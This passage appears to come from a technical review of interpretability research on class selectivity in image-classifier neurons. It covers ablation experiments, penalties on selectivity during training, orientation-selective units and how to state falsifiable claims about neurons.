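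A moderate penalty on selectivity raised accuracy by two points. The penalty reduced accuracy below that of ordinary training only when it lowered average selectivity to about 0.10 or less. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest strength tested.

On CIFAR-10, the penalty did not improve accuracy, but it did little harm. A 20-layer network lost no accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and about 2 per cent when it fell by a factor of 20. A network similar to VGG16 lost about 1 per cent when its selectivity fell by a factor of 10. These networks therefore needed far less class selectivity than they normally develop.

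One objection is that a network could keep its selectivity despite the penalty by spreading it over combinations of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos checked this in two ways. They first compared networks using a measure that ignores rotations and other linear changes to the activations. With all but the weakest penalty, penalized ResNet18 networks differed more from ordinary ones than from each other, so they had not simply rearranged the same activations. They then searched for the combinations of neurons with the highest selectivity. The highest selectivity they found fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. Much of the selectivity in these layers, which are close to the output, may therefore have survived in combinations that a ranking of single neurons would miss.

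The results also apply only to the selectivity index, which does not measure all the information a neuron carries about the class. As an earlier example showed, a neuron can separate sevens perfectly and still have a selectivity close to zero, and a penalized network could keep many such neurons. The experiment shows that high selectivity scores are unnecessary, but not that a network can classify well when its individual neurons carry no class information.

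The gain on Tiny ImageNet is weaker evidence that selectivity is harmful, because many penalties improve test accuracy by reducing overfitting. An equally strong penalty on an unrelated property would show how much of the gain comes from reducing selectivity. Extra selectivity also doesn't always reduce accuracy, since Bertram and colleagues' MNIST networks stayed about as accurate when training made their neurons more specialized. Whether selectivity helps may also depend on how performance is measured. Ranadive and colleagues cite later work by Leavitt and Morcos in which more selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks (deliberately misleading changes to an image), while less selectivity made them more robust to natural corruption.

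### Selectivity early in training

Ranadive and colleagues asked why networks develop class selectivity if trained networks depend on it so little. In the first three blocks of their 50-layer networks, where ablating selective channels had done less harm than random ablation, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training images, then fell over the next three to five passes. In the last block, it rose and stayed high.

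They then applied the selectivity penalty to the first three blocks at a strength of −20. When the penalty began at the start of training, accuracy was significantly lower than in ordinary networks throughout training. When it began after five passes, the networks did almost as well as ordinary ones. Starting it after any of the first four passes did similarly little harm, so only the first pass seemed to matter. Weaker penalties did less harm, and a strength of −1 from the start made little difference.

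The importance of selective neurons therefore depends on when the experimenter intervenes. Ablating selective channels in a trained network can make selectivity seem to matter little, even though preventing it from emerging at the start harms training. Rewarding selectivity during the early passes did not improve accuracy, and strong rewards lowered accuracy.

Calling early selectivity necessary would still be too strong, because when Ranadive and colleagues switched the penalty off after the first few passes, the networks slowly recovered over more than 20 further passes. The early harm may also have a more general cause. Ranadive and colleagues cite earlier research in which corrupted data early in training permanently impaired a network. Strongly penalizing an unrelated property during the same first pass would test whether suppressing selectivity is especially harmful. Ranadive and colleagues'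 experiment has not been repeated on MNIST, where a network may learn most of the task in its first pass.

### Orientation and other features

Other kinds of selectivity may predict ablation damage better than class selectivity does. A neuron is orientation-selective if it responds more to edges at one angle than at others. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Ukita (2018) found that ablating highly orientation-selective channels in convolutional networks lowered accuracy more than ablating less selective ones. Amjad and colleagues add that this held in shallow layers, but that ablating channels in deeper layers had little overall effect.

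The two kinds of selectivity can easily lead to different rankings. A neuron that responds to a long, nearly vertical stroke could help a network recognize ones, fours, sevens and nines. It would have low selectivity for any one digit, but losing it could do great damage. Neuron 12 in the MNIST network of Meyes and colleagues may be an example, since ablating it ruined recognition of exactly those four digits. However, the researchers did not measure its orientation selectivity.

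Ukita's result is evidence that trained networks use orientation-selective neurons, but it does not show whether these neurons matter because of their orientation selectivity. Channels without a preferred angle may simply be weak or noisy. Comparing channels with similar activation strength would help separate these explanations.

More recently, *IRIS* (2026) measured orientation selectivity during the training of vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. Many units were already orientation-selective early in training, and the early and middle layers gained more of them over time, while deeper layers lost selectivity. In the early and middle layers of Ranadive and colleagues' networks, by contrast, class selectivity rose and then faded. This fits the idea that early layers settle on general visual features, though the networks were of different kinds and the *IRIS*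 results are measurements rather than ablations.

Training can also affect which features matter. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* ablated first-layer filters in ImageNet networks according to their sensitivity to colour and fine detail. Some networks were trained normally and others on a "biomimetic" schedule modelled on visual development. Over five training runs, the biomimetic networks depended relatively more on the filters with low sensitivity to colour. Ranking filters from most to least colour-sensitive would therefore put some of the more important ones near the bottom.

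There is also evidence that units selective for broad categories contribute to recognition. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* set face-selective or scene-selective units to zero in a network trained without class labels. The two ablations caused different and predictable recognition deficits. The network had no class outputs, so the researchers added a readout to measure recognition, and the deficits depend partly on how that readout used the units.

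### Claims that an experiment could refute

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that researchers should state claims about neurons so that an experiment could prove them wrong. They improve one claim in four steps:

| Version | Claim | What could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how networks work | Nothing definite, because "foundation" is vague |
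| Weak | If selectivity matters, selective neurons should exist | Finding none |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy | No fall in accuracy |
| Strong | Ablating neurons selective for a feature should lower accuracy on images with that feature, in proportion to their selectivity | No fall, or a fall unrelated to selectivity |

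The weak version is easy to satisfy, since selective neurons may exist by chance or as a by-product of training. The strong version also includes a rival explanation: the network may rely on a combination of neurons more than on any single one. To test this, the experimenter removes a direction from the layer's activations:

$$\mathbf t' = \mathbf t - (\mathbf u\cdot\mathbf t)\,\mathbf u$$

Here $\mathbf t$ lists the neurons' activations and $\mathbf u$ is a unit vector that tracks the feature. If $\mathbf u$ points along one neuron's axis, removing it is ordinary zero ablation of that neuron. If removing a combined direction does more damage than ablating single neurons, the network relies more on the combination.

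In MNIST, neurons might be ranked by how selectively they respond to closed loops. If the network needs the highly ranked neurons to recognize loops, ablating them should lower accuracy mainly on zeros, sixes, eights and nines, and ablating more selective neurons should lower it more. Making this prediction before the ablation prevents the experimenter from fitting an explanation to whatever errors appear.

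This is clearly better than pointing to an interesting neuron, but the strong version also has weaknesses. Copied neurons could make it fail even if the network relies on loops, because ablating either copy alone may do nothing. Removing a combined direction can also create activations that the network never produces. For example, if two ReLU neurons have activations of 3 and 1, removing the direction (0.8, 0.6) changes them to 0.6 and −0.8, but a ReLU neuron never outputs a negative number. A search over many directions will also tend to find one that beats every individual neuron, so the experimenter should choose the direction on separate images and compare it with random directions.

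The wording of the strong claim also goes further than the experiment. Leavitt and Morcos word the claim as selectivity being necessary for the best accuracy, but they also argue that ablation cannot show what a network has to learn. A proportional fall in accuracy would support the claim that the trained network uses selective neurons. Testing whether it had to develop them would still require training with a penalty on selectivity.

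*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) gives a good example of a refutable claim, though in a Sudoku-solving network rather than an image classifier. It tested neurons that seemed to make the network fill a particular cell once only one digit could go there. The researchers collected 1,000 puzzle states with two such cells, then set the neurons for one cell to their average activations. In that cell, the correct digit's probability fell by 0.59, and its score before conversion to a probability fell by 11.4. The correct digit's score in the other cell rose by 0.66. The claim would have failed if neither score had fallen, or if both had. The second cell also controlled for general disruption within the same puzzle.

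Recent tests in image models usually cover only part of such a claim. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* ranked channels using the tail of one Birman cat as the region of interest. The ranking's advantage over random order is good evidence that the classifier uses the top channels. To find out whether those channels matter because of the tail, the researchers would also have to compare images in which the tail is visible with images in which it is hidden.

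*LINE* (2026) changed the image instead of the network, using an image generator to remove the object that a neuron in a 50-layer place classifier seemed to detect and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding neuron's activation to nearly zero. This is evidence about what activates the neuron, but it does not test whether the classifier needs that neuron. The generator also sometimes failed to remove the object or introduced other changes.

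*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) compared activity with causal effect in a vision transformer. The researchers extracted components, which can combine several neurons, from either activations or estimated contributions to the output, then measured whether ablating a component harmed its target class more than other classes. In later layers, activations represented the classes better, but the components that drove the classification differed increasingly from the most active ones, some of which were inhibitory. Ranking by activation in those layers would therefore favour components informative about the class over those that produce the answer.
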